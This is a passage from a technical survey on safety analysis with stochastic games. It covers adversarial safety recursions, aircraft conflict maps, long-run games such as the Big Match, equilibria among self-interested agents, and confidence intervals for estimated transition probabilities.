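The three-night figures are the cubes of the one-night figures because the same game restarts after each safe night. The transition probabilities are the same in all three rows, but the probability of surviving three nights more than doubles from the first row to the last. A safety figure for a system with an opponent therefore means little without a statement of who observes what.

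A thief who knows the guard's strategy, which is to watch the front with probability 4/11, gains nothing from it, because both doors are equally good for him. He gains only if he learns the guard's action, that is, which door the guard has picked tonight. In that case randomizing harms the guard, because the warehouse survives with probability 0.664, compared with 0.7 if the guard always stands at the back.

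Deterministic strategies are enough when the opponent sees the action, because each night then splits into two moves. The guard chooses a door, and the thief responds to that choice. Only one player decides at each move, and that player gains nothing by randomising, just as in an MDP. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games*, describe the general result that deterministic stationary strategies are optimal in finite turn-based games, both for staying safe and for reaching a target.

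### Safety and reach-avoid with continuous states

Ding and colleagues extend the safety and reach-avoid recursions to stochastic hybrid systems with an opponent. At each step, the controller acts after seeing the state, and the opponent acts after seeing both the state and the controller's action. In an earlier version of the work, *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues say they chose this order to be somewhat conservative, because the player who can respond to the other generally has the advantage.

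For safety, the highest probability that the controller can guarantee follows from

$$V_n(s)=1_A(s),\qquad V_k(s)=1_A(s)\,\max_{a}\min_{b}\int V_{k+1}(s')\,P(ds' \mid s,a,b).$$

The only change from the one-player version is the minimum over the opponent's actions. The reach-avoid recursion changes in the same way. The maximising actions form a deterministic Markov policy, called a max-min policy, and the minimising actions form a worst-case strategy for the opponent. The max-min policy succeeds with probability at least $V_0(s)$ against every opponent strategy, and no controller policy does better than $V_0(s)$ against the worst-case strategy.

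The maximum and minimum may not exist when the actions form a continuum, so Ding and colleagues assume that both players' action sets are compact and that, for a fixed state, the probability of landing in any given set of states varies continuously with the two actions. The minimum over $b$ is then attained and varies continuously with $a$, so the maximum over $a$ is attained too. The same assumptions keep every $V_k$ Borel measurable, which is harder to ensure with a nested maximum and minimum than with one player. The transition probabilities may still jump as the state changes, as they do when a relief valve opens at a certain pressure. Finite action sets satisfy both assumptions.

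The guarantee also holds against an opponent who can't see the controller's action, since such an opponent has fewer strategies. But it may then be too low, as 0.7 is for the warehouse when the thief can't see the guard. Ding and colleagues suggest future work on less cautious versions, which would generally require random policies.

A one-step example shows how the calculation works. The system has two modes, and in the first its position $x$ changes according to

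$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+a_t+b_t+w_t.$$

The controller chooses $a_t$ and the opponent chooses $b_t$, both between -1 and 1, and the noise $w_t$ is uniform between -1 and 1. The controller has one step to bring the position between -1/4 and 1/4. From a start between 1/4 and 1/2, the best action is $a=-2x$, which cancels the drift and leaves the next position at $b+w$. The opponent then chooses $b=1$ or $b=-1$. With $b=1$, the next position is uniform between 0 and 2, and the controller succeeds only if it falls between 0 and 1/4, which has probability 1/8.

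If $b$ were always 0, the next position would be uniform between -1 and 1 and the probability would be 1/4. If $b$ were noise, uniform between -1 and 1, the probability would be about 0.234. A modeller who treated a hostile input as noise would therefore report nearly twice the probability that the controller can guarantee.

In this case the opponent gains nothing from seeing the controller's action $a$. An opponent who can't see it can still limit the controller to 1/8 by tossing a fair coin to choose between $b=1$ and $b=-1$. The warehouse is different because the guard's best door depends on the thief's choice, whereas cancelling the drift works well against a push in either direction.

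From further out, the controller can't cancel all of the drift. The probability falls linearly from 1/8 at a distance of 1/2 to zero at 5/8, and stays at zero beyond that. In the second mode, the position halves at each step instead of doubling, and the controller can guarantee a probability of 1/8 from anywhere between 1/4 and 2.

Most applications contain both chance and an opponent. Kamgarpour and colleagues, for example, study a small helicopter that must hover over a moving ground vehicle. They treat model errors and motor noise as chance, but let an opponent choose the vehicle's acceleration within its physical limits, because the driver may be trying to evade the helicopter. The same recursion applies when the opponent is nature, an imagined player who picks an uncertain part of the model.

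### Keeping two aircraft apart

Ding and colleagues apply the safety recursion to two aircraft whose paths may cross. The goal is for aircraft 1 to stay at least 5 nautical miles from aircraft 2. Because aircraft 2's intentions are unknown, they treat it as an opponent. Earlier methods often modelled the other pilot's intentions as random, which requires an estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is.

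The state is the position and heading of aircraft 2 relative to aircraft 1. Both fly at 6 nautical miles a minute, and at each step each aircraft flies straight or turns left or right at one degree per second. Random wind pushes them off course. In the model, the wind changes their relative position less when they are close together, because nearby aircraft experience similar wind.

The 2.5-minute horizon is divided into ten steps of 15 seconds. The recursion runs on a grid of 121 by 81 by 73 points, about 715,000 in all, spaced a quarter of a nautical mile apart in position and 5 degrees apart in heading. For each grid point, it gives the probability of a conflict, meaning that the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, when aircraft 2 behaves in the worst possible way and aircraft 1 responds as well as it can.

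The most useful part of the map is the region where this probability is at least 1 per cent. Outside it, according to the model, aircraft 1 can avoid a conflict for 2.5 minutes with a probability of at least 99 per cent, whatever the other pilot does. When the aircraft are flying at right angles, under the policy aircraft 1 may keep to its course while the other is far away, but must turn as the other approaches the region's boundary. A computer can prepare the whole map in advance from a wind forecast, so the aircraft only has to look up its manoeuvre in a table.

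The map is cautious in two ways. The model assumes that the other pilot is trying to cause a conflict, though few pilots do, and its order of moves lets that pilot respond to a turn the moment it begins, which is impossible. Checking separation only every 15 seconds makes the map slightly less cautious. Two aircraft flying straight at full speed in opposite directions move 3 nautical miles relative to each other between checks, so the model can miss an incursion only if they stay at least 4.77 nautical miles apart.

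The grid is a more serious limitation. Ding and colleagues had no proof that values computed on a grid converge to the true max-min probabilities as the grid becomes finer, so the 99 per cent is a numerical estimate. Computation time also grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables, which they say typically limits such methods to about four, and three aircraft would need six. For busier airspace, they suggest computing the risk for each pair and letting air traffic controllers deal with the riskiest pairs first. This doesn't establish that all the aircraft are safe together, because a turn that avoids one may lead towards another.

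### Reaching a target with no time limit

A discount factor or a fixed horizon makes the distant future unimportant. Without either, an optimal strategy may not exist, even in a game with two actions per player and only one state where the outcome is still undecided.

In the hide-or-run game, a runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the opponent simultaneously waits or throws. The runner gets home if he runs while the opponent waits. He also gets home if he hides while the opponent throws, because the opponent then has no snowball left. If he runs while the opponent throws, the snowball hits him and he loses. If he hides and the opponent waits, they play another round. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits the game to Kumar and Shiau.

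Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, show that the runner can win with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. He runs with some small probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. Whenever the opponent throws, the runner is running with probability only $\varepsilon$, and if the opponent never throws, the runner eventually gets home. If the opponent throws with probability $x$ in each round, the runner wins with probability

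$$1-\frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+x(1-\varepsilon)}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

But the runner has no strategy that wins with probability exactly 1. If the runner always hides, the opponent can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and an opponent who throws in that round hits him with that probability.

The runner has an optimal strategy again if the game has a time limit or is discounted. With $n$ rounds left, he should run with probability $1/(n+1)$, and he gets home with probability $n/(n+1)$. The game has the same structure as Renault's game above, so if play instead stops with probability 0.01 after each round, he should run with probability 1/11 and gets home before the stop with probability 10/11, or about 0.909. As the horizon grows, the probability of winning approaches 1 and the probability of running in any one round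 approaches 0. In the limit the runner always hides, so he never gets home if his opponent keeps waiting.

A higher chance of winning also means a longer wait. To win with probability 0.99, the runner should run with probability about 0.01 in each round, so he stays behind the bush for about a hundred rounds on average if the opponent keeps waiting.

de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent reachability games*, sort starting states by how certain a player can be of reaching the target. From some, the player can force arrival on every trajectory. From others, the player can arrive with probability 1, and from others again, only with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. The runner's start belongs to the last group. In a finite MDP, a player who can come arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also attain it, so this group adds nothing new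 there. The paper gives algorithms that find all three sets of states in a time that grows at most with the square of the size of the game.

### Staying safe with no time limit

Kiefer and colleagues prove that if a player only has to avoid failure and has finitely many actions in each state, some memoryless (stationary) strategy is optimal from every state, even with no time limit. In each state, the strategy sets action probabilities that keep the expected value of the next state at least as high as the value of the current one, whatever action the opponent takes.

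To see why this is enough, suppose the value at the start is 0.8. The expected value is then at least 0.8 after any number of steps. A trajectory has value 0 if it has failed and at most 1 otherwise, so the probability of not having failed yet is at least 0.8. This holds at every step, so the player stays safe forever with probability at least 0.8.

The runner can't use this argument. By always hiding, he keeps his value at 1 in every round, but he also has to arrive.

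The restriction to finitely many actions matters even without an opponent. Kiefer and colleagues give an example with actions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where action $i$ causes a failure with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$. A player who uses actions 10, 11, 12 and so on in turn fails with probability at most $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. Any memoryless strategy has the same positive risk at every step and is certain to fail eventually, so the player needs a clock to keep track of the current step.

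Computing the probability of staying safe forever is harder than proving that an optimal strategy exists. Repeating the safety recursion gives the probability of staying safe over longer and longer horizons. These values approach the true value from above, so an analyst who stops early overstates safety. For the warehouse, the recursion with simultaneous choices gives 0.096 after ten rounds, but the true value is 0 because a thief who plays well is certain to break in eventually.

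Chatterjee and colleagues add lower bounds. Fixing any stationary strategy for the decision-maker turns the game into an MDP for the opponent, and solving that MDP gives the probability the strategy guarantees whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm repeatedly improves the strategy, so the guaranteed probabilities rise towards the value of the game. Improving the mix of actions in one state at a time can get stuck below the value, so the algorithm sometimes changes the strategy in several states at once, using an auxiliary game in which the players take turns. The algorithm may never finish, since the optimal mix can require irrational probabilities, but an analyst can stop once the upper and lower bounds are close enough.

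Even without the rest of the algorithm, such a lower bound can support a claim that a stationary strategy is safe against an opponent.

### The Big Match

Some requirements concern a long-run average, such as the share of days on which a network works despite an attacker. A player may need to remember the past to meet these requirements.

The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day, player 1 continues or stops, and player 2 chooses left or right at the same time. If player 1 continues, he receives 1 that day if player 2 chooses right and 0 if player 2 chooses left. If player 1 stops, he receives 1 that day and every day after if player 2 chose left that day, and 0 if player 2 chose right.

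Player 2 can hold player 1's average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. With discounting, player 1 can also guarantee 1/2 by stopping each day with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.0099 for a discount factor of 0.99. But a strategy that suits one discount factor can do badly over a much longer horizon. If player 2 always chooses right, player 1 collects 1 a day for an average of about 100 days and then stops at the wrong moment. Over 10,000 days, his average is about 0.01.

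No other fixed stopping probability does better in the long run. If the probability is positive, player 2 always chooses right until player 1 stops, and if it is zero, player 2 always chooses left. Varying the probability over time doesn't help either, because player 2 can choose right until player 1 has either stopped or become very unlikely ever to stop, and then choose left forever. Player 1's long-run average is close to zero in both cases.

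Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can do almost as well as 1/2 by watching what player 2 does. In Renault's version of their strategy, player 1 keeps a running score $m$, equal to the number of times that player 2 has chosen right minus the number of times that player 2 has chosen left. He picks a whole number $M$ in advance and stops each day with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

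Player 1 rarely risks stopping when player 2 has often chosen right, and by then he has earned a lot. If player 2 has often chosen left, player 1 has earned little, but stopping looks more attractive and he becomes more likely to do it. He is certain to stop if the score falls to $-M$.

To see that the formula balances these effects exactly, let $k=m+M$ and assign the position a worth of $k/(2(k+1))$. If player 2 chooses left, player 1 wins everything with probability $1/(k+1)^2$, and otherwise $k$ falls by one. If player 2 chooses right, player 1 loses everything with the same probability, and otherwise $k$ rises by one. In both cases the expected worth after the day equals the worth before it, so no sequence of choices by player 2 can reduce the expected worth.

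Renault proves that this strategy guarantees an average of at least

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2T}$$

over $T$ days, for every $T$. With $M=9$, the guarantee is 0.405 over 100 days and 0.450 over 10,000. With $M=99$, it is 0 over 100 days and 0.490 over 10,000. A larger $M$ brings player 1 closer to 1/2 but takes longer to pay off.

The score can grow without limit, and this seems unavoidable. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) recalls that no strategy with a finite memory is nearly optimal for player 1, and *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) studies the limits of adding a clock to a finite memory that player 2 can see. Player 1 needs the memory only because player 2 may change his behaviour. If player 2 chooses left with the same probability $y$ every day, player 1 can toss a fair coin on the first day to decide whether to stop at once or continue forever.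 Stopping earns $y$ a day on average and continuing earns $1-y$, so he expects exactly 1/2 a day without observing anything.

### A value for very long games

*Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a long-run value. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, including games where the players take turns and games like the Big Match, which have a single state that play can leave.

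They proved that each starting state has a number $v$ such that, for any margin $\varepsilon$, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an expected average reward of at least $v-\varepsilon$ in every game longer than some length $N$, and player 2 has a strategy that holds it to at most $v+\varepsilon$. The same strategies work in a game that never ends. A player therefore doesn't need to know how long the game will last, only that it will last long enough. This result is stronger than one Monash announced independently, in which the required length could depend on the opponent's strategy.

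The number $v$ is the limit of the discounted values, scaled as before, as the discount factor approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that this limit exists. Finding strategies that achieve it remained difficult because the optimal strategies for each discount factor can fail over longer horizons, as they do in the Big Match.

Mertens and Neyman's solution is to keep changing the discount factor during play. At each stage, the player uses the optimal stationary strategy for the current discount factor, then adjusts the factor based on the rewards. In Renault's presentation of the proof, good rewards make the player more patient and poor ones make the player focus more on the short run, much like the running score in the Big Match. The player therefore has to observe the rewards. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that the existence of the value relies on this observation, whereas players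 in a discounted game can ignore past actions.

Finding the value of a large game remains difficult. Attia and Oliu-Barton's formula reduces the problem to a single matrix game for each starting state. The matrix has a row for each deterministic stationary strategy of player 1, a column for each of player 2's, and entries that depend on a number $z$. For discounted reward, the value of the original game is the only $z$ at which the matrix game has value zero, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. A similar test gives the long-run value. But with 20 states and two actions per player in each, the matrix has about a million rows and a million columns. When they wrote, it was still an open problem whether any algorithm could compute these values in time polynomial in the size of the game.

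## Planning among agents with aims of their own

Most agents who share a system with the decision-maker are pursuing their own aims, not trying to harm the decision-maker. A driver approaching a junction wants to get through quickly and has as much to lose from a crash as anyone else. Treating this driver as an opponent ignores these aims. When a stochastic game includes them, there is usually no single best strategy, so analysts look for an equilibrium.

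### Nash equilibrium and Markov perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy such that no player could get a higher expected reward by changing only their own. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. If all the strategies are stationary, checking for an equilibrium is easy, because each player's strategy only has to be optimal in the MDP that the others' strategies create. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, note that this check also covers deviations that depend on the whole history.

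An equilibrium is Markov perfect if no agent can gain by changing strategy alone from any state, not just on average over the starting states. Suppose driver 2 threatens to ram any car that enters a junction, so driver 1 stays at home. Neither driver gains by changing strategy alone, because driver 2 never has to carry out the threat. But if a car did enter, driver 2 would do better to let it pass, so this equilibrium is not Markov perfect.

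### Two drivers at a junction

Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly at a narrow junction, and each time both choose at once whether to go or yield. A driver who yields gets 0, and a driver who goes while the other yields gets 1. If both go, they crash, each gets −9, and the game ends.

Suppose both drivers go with the same probability $p$ at every meeting. If both always went or both always yielded, each would gain by switching, so $p$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and going and yielding must be equally good. A driver who yields gets nothing now and faces the same game at the next meeting, so the value of the game satisfies $v=\gamma v$, which means that $v=0$. Going must therefore also be worth 0:

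$$(1-p)\times 1-p\times 9=0,\qquad p=0.1.$$

The probability of a crash is $0.1^2=0.01$ per meeting, and the probability of at least one crash over 100 meetings is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. This equilibrium is Markov perfect, but both drivers risk a crash for an expected reward of 0, which they could also get by always yielding.

The game has two other stationary equilibria, in which one driver always goes and the other always yields. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go at each meeting allows a fairer equilibrium. Both drivers do best to obey it, because a driver who ignores a red light is certain to crash and one who ignores a green light gives up a reward of 1. *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, by Munk and Solan, studies equilibria of this kind, in which all players see a public signal at every stage. The values below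 are for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Behaviour | Crash within 100 meetings | Value to driver 1 | Value to driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes with probability 0.1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 1 goes, driver 2 yields | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver 2 goes, driver 1 yields | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A fair traffic light decides | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The drivers could also take turns without a traffic light. Taking turns is an equilibrium in Markov strategies, and it becomes stationary if the state records whose turn it is.

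### Which equilibrium, and what if someone departs from it

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player has in mind, because all equilibria have the same value and any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. But if each driver follows the equilibrium in which he has priority, both go and they crash at the first meeting, even though neither equilibrium includes a crash.

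Agents therefore need something other than the rewards to select an equilibrium, such as a traffic law, a custom or a signal. They may also reach one by learning, but it may not be the best one for them. Suppose two robots can each take a short or a long route. The long route earns a robot 3 whatever the other does, while the short route earns each robot 4 if both take it and 0 for a robot that takes it alone. The robots are in equilibrium if both take the short route or both take the long one. Both earn more if they take the short route, but a robot that thinks the other is equally likely to take either route expects only 2 from it. The long-route equilibrium is therefore called risk-dominant, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

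An equilibrium also places no limit on the harm to others when one agent deviates from it, only on what the deviator gains. When each driver goes with probability 0.1, a driver who switches to always going still has an expected reward of 0, and so loses nothing by switching. But the switch raises the crash probability from 0.01 to 0.1 per meeting, which makes a crash within 100 meetings almost certain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value to the other driver falls from 0 to about −4.7.

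Mistakes can make a crash-free equilibrium just as dangerous. If the driver who should yield overlooks the other car once in a hundred meetings, the crash probability is again 0.01 per meeting and 0.63 over 100 meetings. The same holds at the traffic light if drivers miss one red light in a hundred.

### When an equilibrium exists

Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies. The proof maps each list of stationary strategies to the players' best responses to it. A fixed-point theorem shows that some list is among its own best responses, which makes it an equilibrium, but gives no quick way to find it.

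The theorem doesn't extend to all games with continuous states. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, presented two discounted games with a continuum of states and finitely many players and actions, and claimed that neither has a stationary equilibrium. The first has deterministic transitions and perfect information, and lacks even an approximate stationary equilibrium. Andrew McLennan found that one of the examples was wrong. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium: Two Examples”*, explain the error and give a new example by Levy.

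The new example shows that stationary equilibria can fail to exist even when transitions are absolutely continuous with respect to one fixed measure, meaning that any set of states with measure zero has zero probability of containing the next state. According to *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022), the game has eight players and states in the interval from 0 to 1, and the measure puts half its weight on the point 1 and spreads the other half evenly over the interval. Replacing continuous states with a grid always produces a finite game with a stationary equilibrium, but Levy's first example shows that the original game may have no stationary equilibrium for it to approximate.

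Stationary equilibria can also fail to exist in finite games without discounting, even when the players want only to stay safe. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen and Raskin, 2019) gives an example in which two players take turns to quit or continue. If player 1 quits, both end up safe with probability 1/2 and both fail with probability 1/4. If player 2 quits, these probabilities are reversed. Each time player 2 continues, he fails with probability 1/4, but play goes on either way. If neither player ever quits, player 1 stays safe and player 2 is certain to fail.

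If player 2 never quits, player 1 shouldn't either, but then player 2 would rather quit. If player 2 sometimes quits, the game is certain to end, so player 1 should quit at every turn to get the better odds. But then player 2 does best never to quit. No pair of stationary strategies is therefore an equilibrium, although some come arbitrarily close. Secchi and Sudderth had already proved that such games have an equilibrium if strategies may depend on who has failed. In this example, player 2's safety probability is 1/2 in one such equilibrium and 8/13 in another, so it depends on which equilibrium is played.

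### Long-run averages with three or more players

For very long games, researchers look for a uniform equilibrium. Solan's definition in *Uniform Equilibrium* requires that, for every $\varepsilon$, a single list of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game and for every discount factor close enough to 1, with nearly the same payoffs throughout. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has a uniform equilibrium. With three players, the strategies may need to change over time, as in a game that Solan takes from Flesch and colleagues. At each stage of that game, every player continues or quits. The game ends when somebody quits, and the players get nothing until then.

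| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If two or more quit together, their payoffs add up to at most 2. The game has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. But it has a non-stationary equilibrium in which player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, and so on in rotation. The expected payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 is willing to randomize because quitting and continuing both give an expected payoff of 1.

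Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player game in which play can leave only one state has a uniform equilibrium. In most earlier proofs, players stay close to a stationary profile and punish anyone who departs from it, but Solan describes a four-player game with no equilibrium of this kind.

According to Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, it was still unknown in July 2026 whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium. Recent progress concerns special cases. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, study games that pay nothing until they end and a positive amount to everyone afterwards. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the joint actions that keep the game going meet a condition, which ensures that in some situations players can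 end the game only by changing their actions together. Their companion paper drops this condition and allows several states that play can leave, but requires a public signal. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that if a device may send private signals at every stage, every finite game has a uniform correlated equilibrium, in which the players have no reason to disobey the device's recommendations.

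### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Even where a stationary equilibrium must exist, finding one can be very hard. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this for coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device picks the joint action in each state and no player would gain by ignoring the device and choosing a strategy alone. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard. Linear programming quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in a game with one state and one step, but in a stochastic game, finding a stationary one that is approximately perfect is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor and accuracy. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, by arguments like the fixed-point theorem above, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

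That proof used games in which the players take turns controlling the transitions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is equally hard when one player controls all the transitions and each player has only two actions. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring stationary strategies. If recommendations may change from step to step, backward recursion finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. In the paper's games, learning algorithms also find one efficiently if the players may choose their stationary strategies using a shared random number drawn at the start. Neither relaxation makes Nash equilibria easy to compute, because computing one is PPAD-hard even in one-step games.

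Most of the difficulty of planning among agents with their own aims disappears when those aims are directly opposed. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) reports that approximate stationary equilibria are in general PPAD-hard to compute at a discount factor of 1/2, even when players take turns. If the players' aims are opposed, Shapley's iteration approximates one quickly at that discount factor, because each state has a single value to use in the next round. When aims are not opposed, a state may have several equilibria, with different payoffs and different effects on earlier choices.

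A planner who faces many agents can still use the easier two-player calculation because, as Neyman notes, what a player can guarantee is the value of a game against one imaginary adversary who controls all the others. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 1,024 for ten other agents with two actions each.

### Choosing an assumption about the others

An analyst can assume that the other agents play an equilibrium, assume that they act in the worst possible way for the planner, or fit a model to their past behaviour. This choice can affect the result of the analysis more than any single transition probability.

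An analyst who assumes equilibrium can model how the others would respond to a new policy in their own interest, as the warehouse thieves would. This requires no records of their behaviour, so it is useful for a system that nobody has built yet. But the analyst must know the others' rewards and which equilibrium they will play. Some equilibria are also implausible as predictions. Suppose a safer car lowers driver 1's cost of a crash from 9 to 4. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, driver 1 behaves as before, but driver 2 now goes with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, because only this probability keeps driver 1 indifferent. The risk of a crash doubles, though real drivers might well respond differently.

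A planner rarely knows other agents' discount factors exactly. Neyman proves that if a finite game has a uniform equilibrium, then for any set of sufficiently similar time preferences, the same strategies form an approximate equilibrium under all of them. He leaves robustness to errors in the transition probabilities as an open problem.

Assuming the worst about the other agents gives a guarantee that holds whatever they want, even if they make mistakes or coordinate. A driver who plans this way always yields and never crashes. The usual objection is that such plans are too cautious, since two drivers who both followed this one would wait at the junction forever. Where waiting is also dangerous, for example because another car could ram a stationary one, the guaranteed probability of safety may be zero for every policy, so it can't be used to choose among them. The analyst can restrict the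 opponent to plausible actions, such as braking within two seconds of seeing an obstacle, but the guarantee then holds only if the other agents keep to those actions.

A model fitted to records of other agents' behaviour replaces assumptions about their motives with evidence, includes ordinary human error and leaves only an MDP to solve. It works well when one newcomer has little influence on a large population. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their behaviour stays fixed, but not while they are all learning. If records show that other drivers go at 5 per cent of meetings, the policy with the highest expected reward is always to go, even though the probability of a crash within 100 meetings is 0.994. Two drivers who both learn this policy from the same records will crash at their first meeting. A small error in the estimate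 can also reverse the policy, since the driver should always go at 9 per cent and always yield at 11 per cent.

To assess a safety claim, an analyst can fix the policy and calculate its risk under each assumption about how others behave. Suppose driver 1 always goes because local custom gives him priority. His probability of a crash within 100 meetings is 0 if everyone follows the custom, 0.63 if other drivers fail to yield at a recorded rate of once in a hundred meetings, and 1 against a driver who wants to crash. His safety depends entirely on the custom, so he could lose it if other drivers' habits changed, even if his own driving didn't.

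## Estimating the transition measure and how far its errors carry

At the junction, the best policy depends on whether the other driver goes in 9 or 11 per cent of meetings. An analyst needs records of about 3,500 meetings to estimate a frequency near 10 per cent to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. Few models are built from that much data for every entry in the table, and small errors in the entries can add up over the horizon.

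### Where the probabilities come from

Modellers get transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions, physical models, simulators and experts. Counts come from the real system, but they vary by chance. They can also mislead if operators don't report every failure or if the records come from conditions different from those being modelled.

A physical model, such as the thermostat's heat equation, also covers states that nobody has observed. Its errors come from wrong equations and constants. If the thermostat's noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, a heated room at 75°F would exceed 80°F a minute later with probability 0.17 instead of 0.07.

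Drawing more samples from a simulator brings the estimates closer to the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from the real system's. A million simulated repairs would determine the simulator's failure rate to within about 0.0004, but real repairs could still fail twice as often.

Experts can name outcomes that haven't happened yet, but nobody sees enough cases to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 by experience. An analyst can combine an expert's judgement with data by treating the judgement as extra records. If an expert puts the failure rate of repairs at 2 per cent, and the analyst gives this the weight of 100 repairs, 10 failures in 200 real repairs bring the estimate to 12/300, or 4 per cent. The weight of 100 is also a judgement, but it matters less as real records accumulate.

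### From counts to intervals

Suppose that 10 of 200 recorded repairs ended in failure. The estimated probability is 0.05, the figure in the machine's table. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives an interval around it. Let $X$ be the number of failures in 200 independent repairs that each fail with probability $p$. The ends of the 95 per cent interval solve

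$$\Pr(X\ge 10 \mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le 10 \mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025,$$

which gives 0.024 and 0.090. Below 0.024, ten or more failures would be too surprising, and above 0.090, ten or fewer would be. Intervals built this way contain the true probability in at least 95 per cent of studies.

A simpler method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average whatever the true probability is. It gives a much wider interval, 0.05 ± 0.096. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Hoeffding intervals with a plain estimate and with a method that updates its intervals as data arrive. All three converge to the true probabilities if every transition keeps recurring, but only the Hoeffding intervals have a guarantee for finite data.

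Even the exact interval allows a wide range of survival probabilities. If the chance of returning to N stays at 0.6 and only the split between D and F changes, a machine that starts in N and always gets repaired in D survives 100 steps with probability 0.72 at the low end of the interval and 0.32 at the high end, compared with 0.514 in the table.

### Many intervals at once

The machine's table has seven entries that are neither 0 nor 1. If each has its own 95 per cent interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability could be as high as 35 per cent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). In a model with 1,000 such entries, as many as 50 intervals would miss on average.

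*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses the standard correction, which divides the permitted error probability equally among the uncertain entries. For the machine, each interval may then miss the true value with probability at most 0.05/7, and the interval for a failed repair widens to 0.018–0.107. *RECREG* (2026) instead bounds the error of each row as a whole, so the machine would need only three bounds.

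Another problem arises when analysts compute intervals from their samples and keep sampling until the result is precise enough, as is common. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a 95 per cent interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, not for one chosen because the interval looked good. If an analyst checks often enough, intervals whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ samples are certain to exclude the true value at some point. According to the paper, this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of most published methods of this kind.

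Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value however long sampling continues, so the analyst can stop at any time. In their tests, their software needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

### How one-step errors add up

The size of an error in a row of the table is its total variation distance, which *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For a finite table, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. Suppose the estimate $\hat P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true measure $P$ in every row:

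$$\sup_{B}\bigl|P(B \mid s,a)-\hat P(B \mid s,a)\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

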